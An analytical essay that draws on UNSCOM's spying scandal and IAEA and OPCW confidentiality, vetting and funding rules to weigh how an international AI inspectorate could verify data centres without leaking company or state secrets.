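Ekéus needed weapons experts immediately, and few governments had any. In an interview for a Yale oral history project, he said that he could recruit chemical weapons specialists fairly widely, because many countries had studied how to protect their troops (Ekéus, 1998). But six or seven countries supplied almost all the biologists. Only four nuclear powers lent people who understood nuclear weapons design, and most of the missile experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany.

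China refused to lend missile experts. Ekéus thought this was because people who work together every day eventually start comparing how they do things at home. He treated nationality as a secondary concern.

The permanent staff in New York planned each mission. The borrowed experts met and trained in Bahrain, then usually spent one to two weeks in Iraq. At the end of 1993 the commission had 35 staff in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad, according to a United Nations report. An AI inspectorate would face similar pressure to borrow experts in its first year, and from even fewer countries, because most people who have trained frontier models work in the United States or China.

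Borrowed experts eventually went back to the governments that had sent them. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in the Boston Globe, reported Ekéus as saying that inspectors signed a contract never to reveal their findings to their own governments or the public. But in January 1999 a senior American official, apparently seeing nothing improper in it, told reporters that the United States had debriefed its people after they left UNSCOM. The contract therefore did little to protect Iraq's information from the government that supplied the most help.

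### What UNSCOM gained from intelligence services

Ekéus also wrote to many governments asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons. At first only the United States replied. Other governments became more willing to help as UNSCOM showed that it could keep their information secret, and more than 30 eventually contributed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). When members of the US Congress wanted UNSCOM to name the companies that had supplied Iraq's programmes, Ekéus refused. He discussed each company only with the government of the country where it was based.

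Ekéus did not consider all this intelligence reliable. He said that in the early years governments often packaged it to steer inspectors in a particular direction. UNSCOM's analysts compared it with what inspectors had seen, and he thought the analysts came to know more about Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence agency.

The American U-2 spy plane was the most visible contribution. Its American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, an arrangement Ekéus hoped would stop Iraq from hanging him as a spy if it shot him down. A few days before each flight, UNSCOM told Iraq where the plane would enter and gave a 14-hour period in which it would arrive, but did not say what it would photograph. If Iraq did not acknowledge the notice, the United States would let the plane fly only under the protection of its combat aircraft, which turned a UN inspection flight into an American military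 operation. German and later Chilean helicopter crews looked more closely at suspicious sites, and Ekéus estimated that about nine in ten turned out to be innocent.

Some intelligence tips could matter a great deal. In June 1991 satellite observations led a team under the American inspector David Kay to a site where Iraq was hiding equipment for its nuclear programme. Iraqi officials refused to let the team in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of trucks leaving by the back. When the inspectors gave chase, Iraqi guards shot at them.

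Intelligence also helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In 1995 UNSCOM confronted Rihab Taha, an Iraqi microbiologist, with documents from Israel about Iraq's purchase of ten tons of growth media, the nutrients used to grow microbes. Iraqi hospitals used about 200 kilograms a year, so ten tons would have lasted them fifty years. Taha admitted that her laboratory had produced botulinum toxin and anthrax.

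An early incident had already shown how easily inspectors on loan from a government could go back to working for it. In September 1991 Kay's team found documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The inspectors used a satellite telephone to report their findings directly to the US State Department. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, called Kay a CIA agent, and the UN later apologised for the calls, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Ekéus said he objected strongly and stopped the practice.

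### Eavesdropping on the people who hid the weapons

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was looking for both Iraq's weapons and the organisation that hid them. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had helped run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Ekéus said UNSCOM learned far more from the defection about how Iraq concealed things, for example by moving them around on trucks.

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991, suggested listening to the people who directed the trucks. On a visit to Israel in 1995, he asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekéus approved the idea in 1996. The Washington Post described the operation on 8 January 1999, in an article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*.

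Inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of several Iraqi security organisations, and couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The transcripts included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. The transcripts arrived too late to help the inspectors catch anyone, but they showed how the concealment worked.

The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same radio frequencies for both. Anyone listening to those frequencies for signs of hidden missiles could therefore also learn about the president's security. Ekéus said he explained this to members of the Security Council in early 1997. Ritter told the Globe his team discarded anything about the president's personal safety. But foreign agencies decoded the intercepts, and UNSCOM could not make them discard their own copies.

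In the spring of 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that collects communications intelligence. American officials said the change protected inspectors, who could have been in danger if Iraq had found scanners on them. Ritter said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw because it wanted full control of the results.

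Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only extracts. Washington allowed just two people at UNSCOM to see the extracts: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and Charles Duelfer, his American deputy. Ritter lost his access and resigned in August, complaining that UNSCOM had not received any briefings from the new system. American officials insisted that they had passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM could not verify this, and its staff became so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to inspect raw material at the NSA.

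UNSCOM originally controlled the collection of its own evidence, though it needed help decoding it. After the spring of 1998, it depended on one government to decide what was relevant. An AI inspectorate would be similarly dependent if it let one member state process all the data from its monitoring devices, because even if that state were honest, nobody else could confirm that the processing was honest.

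### The antennas hidden in the camera system

The story became public on 6 January 1999, three weeks after UNSCOM had left Iraq. The Washington Post had known much of it since the previous autumn but held back details of the methods because officials said publishing them would harm national security. Its report, which The Irish Times reprinted as Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, cited unnamed confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan who said he had convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped American spying. The Globe published Ritter's account on the same day.

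Annan's spokesman said that Annan had no evidence, only "rumours". According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan had asked Butler about the allegations, and Butler had categorically denied them. The statement also pointed out that the Security Council, not Annan, was responsible for overseeing UNSCOM.

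American officials confirmed the eavesdropping the following day. They said its purpose was to help UNSCOM and that anything they learned about the Iraqi leadership was a bonus. They also said that no American on the inspection teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels.

On 2 March the Post published a more damaging report by Gellman (1999), based on documents and accounts from American government employees describing a classified operation. UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi factories and research sites, part of a monitoring system that grew to cover more than 300 places. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

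According to Gellman, the Americans who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which aircraft and satellites could not easily intercept. The messages were useful to American military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

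An American official said that Washington wanted its own access because a multinational body might not keep operating as it had. Officials had considered the damage that discovery would do to international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely. They did not tell Ekéus or Butler, but Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Duelfer so that he could stop UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering. Duelfer did not return the Post's calls.

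Ekéus said he did not believe the report, because Iraqi technicians regularly dismantled the relays and would have found the antennas. Butler's spokesman said Butler knew nothing about it. Privately, Butler reportedly said that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". The State Department spokesman, James Rubin, would neither confirm nor deny the report, although officials had flatly rejected such accusations a week earlier.

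Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, wrote that UNSCOM's leaders knew about the radio scanners, which were meant to find weapons, but apparently did not know about the antennas, which had a different purpose. The table shows how well established each claim is.

| Claim | Standing | Evidence and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent UNSCOM staff, aircraft and intelligence | Documented | UN reports; Ekéus discussed it openly |
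| Inspectors recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security forces | Admitted | US officials confirmed it in January 1999; Ekéus said the UN controlled the work |
| The United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998 and kept some of the results | Admitted | US officials confirmed it; Butler denied having handed over the function |
| British and Israeli analysts interpreted recordings | Reported by several sources | Unnamed US and UN officials, and Ritter |
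| Americans hid antennas in the camera relays without telling UNSCOM's leaders | Alleged, with strong evidence | Unnamed US employees and classified documents; Ekéus doubted it and Washington did not comment |
| CIA officers on an inspection team may have organised a coup attempt in June 1996 | Alleged | Ritter, who did not offer proof of all his claims, as CBS News noted |
| The United States used the intercepts to choose bombing targets in December 1998 | Unproven | The bombs hit several organisations that UNSCOM had been watching, but Lynch found no proof of a link |

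Britain seems to have helped with the scanners without knowing about the antennas. According to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and suspected an American listening operation at the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted the agent's message, and in May 1997 its communications intelligence agency, GCHQ, asked the NSA for an explanation but did not get one.

The antennas are the closest precedent for what could go wrong with monitoring devices in AI data centres. One country's technicians designed, installed and maintained the relays. UNSCOM's director of operations, himself an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer over how little he was told, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel. Some UNSCOM technicians detected unexplained bursts of radio traffic but could not trace them. The gateway design by Cankaya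 and colleagues is meant to prevent such an arrangement by having both sides supply parts and letting each examine the signals leaving the building.

### Whether inspections needed spies, and whether spies ended them

UNSCOM's defenders argue that it needed national intelligence. According to a Washington Institute analysis, UNSCOM could not collect intelligence itself, and its experts evaluated what governments gave them before acting on it. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, also thought some countries had to be kept out, because sharing secret information with every member state would never work. Porter Goss, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, suspected that the leaks came from governments and UN officials who wanted to placate Iraq and weaken the inspections.

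The opposite view is that ties to intelligence services ruined the inspectorate. Gellman wrote that dependence on contributing governments led to deceptions that helped to destroy UNSCOM. In Moghadam's summary of a Washington Institute forum, one speaker accepted that Iraqi obstruction had forced UNSCOM to make an extraordinary effort to find information, but concluded that the United States "perverted the UNSCOM process".

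The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates intelligence that governments gave UNSCOM from intelligence they collected through it. Satellite pictures, U-2 photographs and the Israeli documents led to discoveries, and UNSCOM could check them for itself. There is much less evidence that the eavesdropping helped. Iraq's main nuclear facilities, its hidden missiles and its biological weapons programme were all known before the scanners went into use in 1996. Ritter said that by 1998 the system "worked like a charm", but American officials conceded that the decoded messages had come too late to help inspectors at the time. The same officials said the material Washington kept for itself had been of little use against the Iraqi government, which would mean that the United States damaged UNSCOM for little gain.

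Iraq's conduct did more than the spying to stop the inspections. In spring 1991, years before anyone installed a hidden antenna, inspectors found burnt documents at Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. Ekéus estimated that Iraq initially declared only about half of its Scud missiles and 60 percent of its chemical weapons. It concealed its biological programme for four years. In 1998 it banned inspections in August and monitoring at the end of October, readmitted the inspectors in November and then obstructed them again. UNSCOM left on 16 December, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, and American and British aircraft began bombing.

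The disclosures in January therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal. Support for UNSCOM in the Security Council had been weakening since 1997, when Russia and France began pressing for less intrusive monitoring. But the disclosures probably did make it impossible for UNSCOM to return to Iraq. They gave Iraq a reason for refusing that other governments could accept, and gave UNSCOM's critics on the Council a reason to abolish it. Council members were criticising Butler before the story broke, and on 4 February he announced that he would not seek another term, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

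Rubin argued that the affair would not harm other arms control agreements, because those were voluntary, while the Security Council had imposed the inspections on Iraq. This is little reassurance for an AI inspectorate, because China or the United States could leave an AI treaty if it discovered that inspectors had spied on it, whereas Iraq could not legally withdraw from its obligations.

### New rules for the inspectors and their sources

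On 30 January 1999 the Security Council appointed a panel, chaired by Brazil's UN ambassador, Celso Amorim, to decide how inspections in Iraq could resume. Eleven of its 20 members came from UNSCOM, including Duelfer, and three from the IAEA, so it was not a detached inquiry into what had gone wrong. The panel did not investigate the spying, but several of its recommendations responded to it.

*Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible and limit its use of government-paid staff. All employees should sign an enforceable agreement. Governments could give the inspectorate intelligence but should receive none in return, although the two sides could discuss a report to clarify it. The inspectorate should buy its own monitoring technology, and qualified people should maintain it to set specifications.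 Inspectors should learn about Iraqi sensitivities before they arrived. The panel wanted inspections to be at least as intrusive as before.

The panel would have kept a renovated UNSCOM, but in December the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC through Resolution 1284. Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. The resolution called for staff from as many countries as possible and made them subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Russia and Iraq then opposed Ekéus as the new head, partly because of his ties to UNSCOM, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The job went to Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA.

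Blix turned the panel's principles into procedures in a plan that the United Nations (2000) published in April:

- **Employment.** The UN would pay the staff. Experts on a reserve list would train first and receive UN contracts when Blix called on them. UNMOVIC could use an expert whose government was paying only in special circumstances and with his express approval.
- **Intelligence.** Governments could submit intelligence only through Blix or a single office. The official who ran that office would judge how useful it was, and would share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named.
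- **Equipment.** A division of UNMOVIC would install and maintain all its equipment.
- **Training.** Courses would cover weapons, ordinary industry, local customs and how to handle confrontations.

According to RFE/RL, Blix told reporters that he would immediately fire anyone who took instructions from a government, and that UNMOVIC would not pass intelligence to others. He thought these guarantees would eventually interest Iraq, because UNSCOM's borrowed experts had at least felt some loyalty to the governments that employed them.

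The new rules deprived UNMOVIC of experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. De Messieres reported that summer that some Council members were also pressing Blix not to hire knowledgeable veterans, to placate Iraq. Better employment contracts did not overcome Iraq's objections. It refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years and gave way only when the United States was threatening war.

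### How well the new rules held

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, which was too short to show whether the rules could keep intelligence agencies out. As the first inspectors arrived in Baghdad in November 2002, Blix said he could not rule out that there were spies among them but would order any he discovered to leave, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

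Contact with American intelligence agencies continued. *The Lead-up to Renewed Inspections*, a chapter of a 2004 US congressional report, describes quarterly briefings between the agencies and the UN from 1998 to 2001. In the autumn of 2002, an American weapons intelligence centre created a staff to support the new inspections. Neither arrangement necessarily broke the rules, which allowed governments to give UNMOVIC as much information as they liked. The rules prohibited passing information back to governments, and the report's account of the briefings does not make clear whether this happened.

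UNMOVIC also tried to depend less on secret sources. It hired an American and a French company to search the news media, and the American company found about 100,000 reports, fewer than one percent of them relevant, according to a Washington Institute summary. It compared new satellite images with an archive of 14,000 older ones. These sources were less likely to compromise the inspectors, but they took a lot of sifting.

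UNSCOM's most obvious weakness was that its inspectors worked for governments with their own interests in Iraq. UN contracts dealt with this, but they could not prevent an inspector from secretly reporting home or a government from learning something through the permitted contacts. Blix's plan allowed UNMOVIC to tell intelligence services what information it particularly wanted, which also showed them which sites UNMOVIC was worried about.

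An AI inspectorate would find it equally hard to receive intelligence from states without passing any back. Suppose American intelligence reported an undeclared data centre in China, and inspectors went there and found one. Their report to member states would confirm the American information without anyone breaking a rule. China would learn that the United States had a source and would start looking for it. The inspectorate could partly conceal its use of tips by adding randomly chosen sites to every inspection programme, so that a visit would not in itself prove there had been a tip.

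## How to keep inspectors from taking AI secrets

In UNSCOM's spying scandal, governments used inspections for their own purposes. An AI inspectorate would also face a danger from its own staff, who would see secrets that rival companies would pay for. A dishonest inspector could take some of them without help from any intelligence service.

### What an inspector could carry away

Model weights would be the worst loss, because a thief could use the model without repeating months of training on thousands of chips. A one-terabyte model fits on a memory stick and takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Sixteen Nvidia H100s have enough memory to run the copy.

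Training methods are easier to steal, because an inspector can remember them and no search at the gate would find them. Suppose an inspector noticed a way of preparing data that cut the computation needed for training by a third. A rival with 20,000 chips could then do work that would otherwise take 30,000. At $30,000 a chip, the idea could be worth $300 million to the rival.

An inspector who checked how well a company protected its weights would also learn where the protection was weak. Inspections could also leak military information. War on the Rocks points out that someone checking whether a training run stayed below a threshold might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

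OPCW inspectors also see secrets at chemical plants, including production data that competitors would like to have. But someone who steals a chemical process still has to build a plant, learn to run it and buy the raw materials. Stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips. A training method is more like a chemical process, since a rival needs its own chips and engineers to use it.

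One cluster may serve customers, scientists and an army, so inspectors could hardly look for forbidden work without seeing some of the rest. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cited in War on the Rocks, see a similar problem with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, but not with missile silos, which are easy to recognise.

### Secrecy rules at the IAEA and the OPCW

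Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement obliges the agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except its own board and staff who need the information for safeguards work. Another set of safeguards rules, in IAEA (2026), places a similar duty on each staff member.

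The exception for the board matters because governments sit on it. A rival government can lawfully read much of what inspectors find through the board, even if no inspector leaks anything.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and may not record anything unrelated to compliance. Each job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but the annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date.

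The OPCW's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), has three levels of classification. Information is "restricted" if its disclosure would harm the interests of a state or company, "protected" if disclosure could do substantial damage, and "highly protected" if it would do serious damage. The highest level can include process diagrams, photographs of a site and lists of customers. The state that supplies the information chooses its level. It may not use classification to hide a violation, or to withhold information that the convention entitles other members to see.

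Two of the rules would suit AI especially well. States may keep highly sensitive papers at the inspected site, where inspectors can read them during a visit but not take them away. Inspectors must also treat any sensitive information they see by accident as highly protected. The policy recognises that people can acquire information just by being present, and that their clothes and belongings could carry it.

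If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate. If there is enough evidence to justify a full inquiry, the Director-General can suspend a suspected employee or cut off their access during the inquiry. The accuser and the accused receive a full report, and other members can ask for a version without the secrets. A dissatisfied state can take the case to a special commission.

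The penalties are much weaker, particularly for people who have left. The Director-General can censure former employees in writing, bar them from working for the OPCW again and take away benefits such as staff savings fund payments. In serious cases, the Director-General may also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

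In 2020 the OPCW announced that two former inspectors had breached its confidentiality rules in a dispute over the findings of its investigation of a chemical attack at Douma, Syria. The case was not about a company's secrets.

A written censure would do little to deter an inspector who could sell a company's secret for millions of dollars, so members of an AI treaty would need to make leaking company secrets a crime under their own laws. They would also need to decide who compensates a company for a leak, since few companies would willingly admit inspectors if nobody were liable.

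### Covering equipment and escorting inspectors

Managed access lets a state hide things that have nothing to do with compliance. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

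The same rules let a state log off its computers, which would defeat the purpose of most AI inspections. The rules' limits on sample analysis are a better precedent for AI. A chemist can learn that a sample contains no sarin without learning what it does contain, and a test of an AI model could similarly report only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement allows a state's representatives to accompany inspectors, as long as this does not delay or impede the inspectors. Escorts can stop an inspector from entering the wrong room or photographing a screen. In a data centre, at least one escort would have to be a company engineer, because a government official might not realise that a line of code was valuable. Escorts cannot stop inspectors from remembering code they have seen.

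A company would probably claim that almost everything was secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for such claims. An operator that wants information protected must identify the document and give its reasons in full. The NRC then weighs the operator's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. For AI, an arbitrator acceptable to both the inspectorate and the inspected state might be better than a national regulator, since a government might side with its own companies.

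### Iraq, The Hague and Iran

The evidence is thin for the claim, sometimes made, that Iraqis used knowledge gained from the IAEA to evade its inspectors. Khidhir Hamza, a defector who described himself as the former head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, claimed in *Saddam Conceals Weapons Well* (2002) that Iraq translated a 1980 IAEA report on the signs of such a programme and used it as a guide to misleading inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information About Nuclear Weapons* describes how Iraq also searched the agency's database of nuclear literature, but it too draws on Hamza. These were published documents, so neither account shows an insider giving away secrets.

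*Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* blames the need to give Iraq notice, and the limits on what inspectors could do there, for how much they missed before 1991. An AI inspectorate should assume that cheats will read its published procedures. It would gain more by keeping secret which servers and records it plans to check than by hiding the procedures.

Spies from outside are a better-documented threat. On 10 April 2018 four intelligence officers from Russia, an OPCW member, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the back for hacking its wifi network, according to HSToday. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* recounts that Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April with British help. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Authorities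 Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018) reported that the OPCW was working at the time to identify the substance used in an attack that March.

An AI inspectorate's headquarters would be an even more attractive target if it held the secrets of every frontier developer. Leaving sensitive records at the developers' sites would reduce what a hacker could steal from one network. The inspectorate would still depend on its host country for protection, as the OPCW acknowledged in its statement on the operation (OPCW, 2018). But a host country capable of catching foreign spies could also spy on the inspectorate.

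In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, Iran's atomic energy chief, accused Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, a longer account from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, does not identify any document or fact that Grossi gave away. It stresses that the IAEA's board adopted a resolution against Iran in June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities.

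Information from inspections could have reached Iran's enemies without a leak. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows the agency to give its board specific information about inspections. The United States sits on the board, so American officials could lawfully read reports about Iranian sites before the United States bombed some of those sites.

In August 2026 Eslami also said that the IAEA could not visit damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). At the end of November Iran was still rejecting the agency's demands and also wanted the strikes condemned (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026). Whatever Eslami's motives, Iran's fear that its enemies could use inspection findings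 in further attacks is plausible.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expected fears about revealing the locations of data centres to be manageable, because nearly all states had disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those two countries could deter an attack, and the argument is weaker for countries that could not, such as Iran. Countries without nuclear weapons may be more reluctant to hand over the floor plan of a valuable data centre, especially under a treaty like MIRI's draft, which would allow members to bomb AI hardware as a last resort.

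### Who would vet the inspectors

An international body has no intelligence service to investigate its recruits, but it could ask governments to investigate them, as the European Commission does. The Commission employs the inspectors who check civil nuclear material in the European Union under the Euratom treaty. Like other Commission staff, they need clearance to see information classified above the lowest level, and their home countries' security authorities investigate them.

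EU members accept inspectors vetted by their home governments because they generally trust each other's security services. The United States is very unlikely to accept a Chinese inspector because Beijing vouched for them. A government that can withdraw an inspector's clearance can also end their career, so the inspector may hesitate to sign a report the government dislikes, even if it gives no instructions.

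| Who would do the vetting | What they could find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate | False qualifications, shares in AI companies, undeclared employers | Would rarely detect a trained spy |
| The inspector's home government | Criminal record, debts, foreign contacts | Gains a hold over the inspector, who may be its own spy |
| The state to be inspected | Anything its intelligence service knows | Could reject inspectors for being too good |
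| Several governments together | More than any one of them | Each would collect private details about foreign inspectors |

The difficulty with joint vetting is deciding how much information to share. If American and Chinese officials shared everything they knew about a candidate's debts and family, each side could use it for blackmail. If they shared only a yes or no, neither would know whether the other had good reasons.

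The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears employees to see confidential information about that state. For inspectors, the proposal to designate them counts as notice. An AI inspectorate could check inspectors' finances and past employers itself, then give states a similar chance to raise concerns. It could accept national clearance as extra evidence but not require it as a condition of employment, so that no government could remove an inspector by withdrawing clearance.

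All of these methods would miss some people, including those who turned dishonest after passing. If one in a hundred people who passed vetting were spies, an inspectorate with 300 inspectors and evaluators would have about three. The inspectorate should set its access rules on the assumption that some of its staff are spies.

### An access plan for one data centre

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, under a treaty that limits the size of training runs and requires tests for dangerous capabilities. They leave phones, watches and laptops at the gate, and use inspectorate equipment that never leaves the building. Each inspector works with a partner from another country. A company engineer and a host-government official escort them at all times except during interviews.

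| Role | Room | What they see | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspectors | Data hall | Chips, seals and cables in servers they choose; no screens | Number of chips and list of broken seals |
| Device engineers | Cable rooms | The inside of monitoring devices, but not the data passing through | Hashes of the traffic and results of tampering checks |
| Records analysts | Locked reading room | Time and number of chips for each job, with codes for project names | Number of unexplained chip-days |
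| Model testers | Test room | A model's answers to agreed tests | Pass or fail |
| Code readers | Locked reading room | Code for a few jobs that the analysts choose | Whether the code matches the declaration |
| Interviewers | Private meeting room | Employees, one at a time | Whether the inspectorate needs to investigate further |
| Nobody | Sealed computer room | The weights, which only the computers there can read | Whether a repeated calculation gave the declared result |

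Nobody needs to read the weights, because a person could learn almost nothing from billions of numbers. The sealed room would hold a small version of the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, with guards and locks from both sides. A company might prefer this to sending its model elsewhere. But the United States and China would each have to trust a room on the other's territory, which would be much harder than trusting one in a neutral country.

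Giving inspectors separate roles limits what any one of them can reconstruct. A hardware inspector would know the size of the cluster but not what it was training, while a code reader would know the method but could not take notes. Two inspectors could reconstruct more if they compared what they remembered, so code readers should probably come from countries without frontier developers, though few such people would be able to judge the code.

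This would take more staff. If hardware inspectors, device engineers and records analysts all went on a routine visit, the team would have six members rather than the four assumed in the earlier staffing estimate, and the inspectorate would need 360 visiting inspectors instead of 240.

### What each restriction would cost

War on the Rocks argues that any gain in assurance may expose something valuable, while limiting that exposure leaves more uncertainty. It draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this tradeoff to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to know its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it in a later war.

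Suppose a company had tampered with 25 of its 2,500 servers to hide forbidden work. Hardware inspectors who could open any 100 servers at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25. If the company could declare 250 servers too sensitive to open, it would include all 25, and the chance would fall to zero. A much better compromise would be to let inspectors choose any server but have the company move sensitive work off it and wipe its memory first. Inspectors could still see physical tampering, although a cheating company would have time to remove forbidden software.

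Daily totals from the logs would show when a laboratory started a training run, when the run failed and how soon it resumed. War on the Rocks warns that even summary figures could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Quarterly totals would conceal most of this, but a five-week run could finish before the inspectorate saw any figures. Keeping daily records in the reading room would be a reasonable compromise if analysts visited often enough to catch such runs.

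Without access to the code, inspectors would find other evidence, such as power readings, harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access could help, because inspectors could record how the chips behave while running a program they know, then compare later readings with those records after they leave. One supervised week with the code might therefore be more useful than months of meter readings without it, until the company changed its software.

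Reporting only whether a model passed or failed would protect its details, but governments could not tell whether it had passed easily or barely, and outside experts could not check whether the company had trained it to underperform. A second pair of testers could repeat the tests, but they too could report only pass or fail. Testers might keep full transcripts in the reading room for a year so that another team could examine them if someone challenged the verdict.

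Today's analysts may find nothing sensitive in a stored record such as a power log, but better AI tools could later extract secrets from it, possibly by combining it with satellite images and job advertisements. Destroying the log would remove that risk but would also destroy evidence for reopening a case. Instead, the inspected state could keep the log while the inspectorate kept only a cryptographic hash of it. The inspectorate could use the hash to check whether the state had altered the log, but the state could still refuse to produce it.

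A War on the Rocks article calls the goal "filterability", meaning that an inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, without relying on their promises to ignore everything else. Checking inspectors' equipment before it left the building would help, but nobody can check what inspectors remember. The article calls it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier AI could meet this standard against a hostile state.

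Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that confidential computing and monitoring devices could give inspectors assurance while exposing fewer secrets. In theory, the hash scheme seems to offer more assurance while revealing little secret information. But engineers still have to open the devices, and a state that distrusts the devices will want more inspectors on site.

Checking some rules exposes much less than checking others. If a treaty only capped the number of chips at each site, hardware inspectors could check it without anyone seeing a log or a line of code. The company would reveal the size of its cluster, which satellite images and its electricity supply may already suggest. To check limits on training runs, the inspectorate would also need logs, device engineers and probably some access to code. Rules about how a company protects its weights would be the most awkward to check, because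 a full report would list weaknesses useful to a thief. The inspectorate could describe the weaknesses to the company privately and tell governments only whether it had fixed them on time.

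## Who pays, and what control the payers gain

An inspectorate would depend on its funders even if it kept every secret. Governments have influenced the older inspectorates by freezing their budgets, choosing which projects to fund and paying late.

### Three budgets and how members share them

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Nearly all of it comes from assessed contributions, the shares each member state must pay. Nuclear verification accounts for €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating budget, and the rest covers work such as nuclear safety, medicine and administration. Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the operating budget. The OPCW's annual budget is much smaller, at €83 million ($91 million), according to Deutsch (2026), *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

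Both organisations base their method of dividing costs among members on the UN's. The UN starts with each country's share of world income, gives discounts to poor and heavily indebted countries, and applies a floor of 0.001 percent and a ceiling of 22 percent. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) adjusts those figures because the IAEA's membership differs slightly from the UN's. The United States pays a base rate of 25 percent, or about €110 million. Each of the 21 smallest contributors pays 0.001 percent, or about €4,400. The agency multiplies every other member's UN share by 0.962 so that the shares total 100 percent.

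For example, a country with a UN share of 5 percent would have an IAEA share of 4.81 percent. It would owe at least €8.3 million for safeguards and about €12.8 million for the agency's other work. The agency calculates safeguards contributions separately because it used to discount them for many members. It has almost phased out the discount, but one group still pays 88 percent of its normal share, and 32 other states make up the difference.

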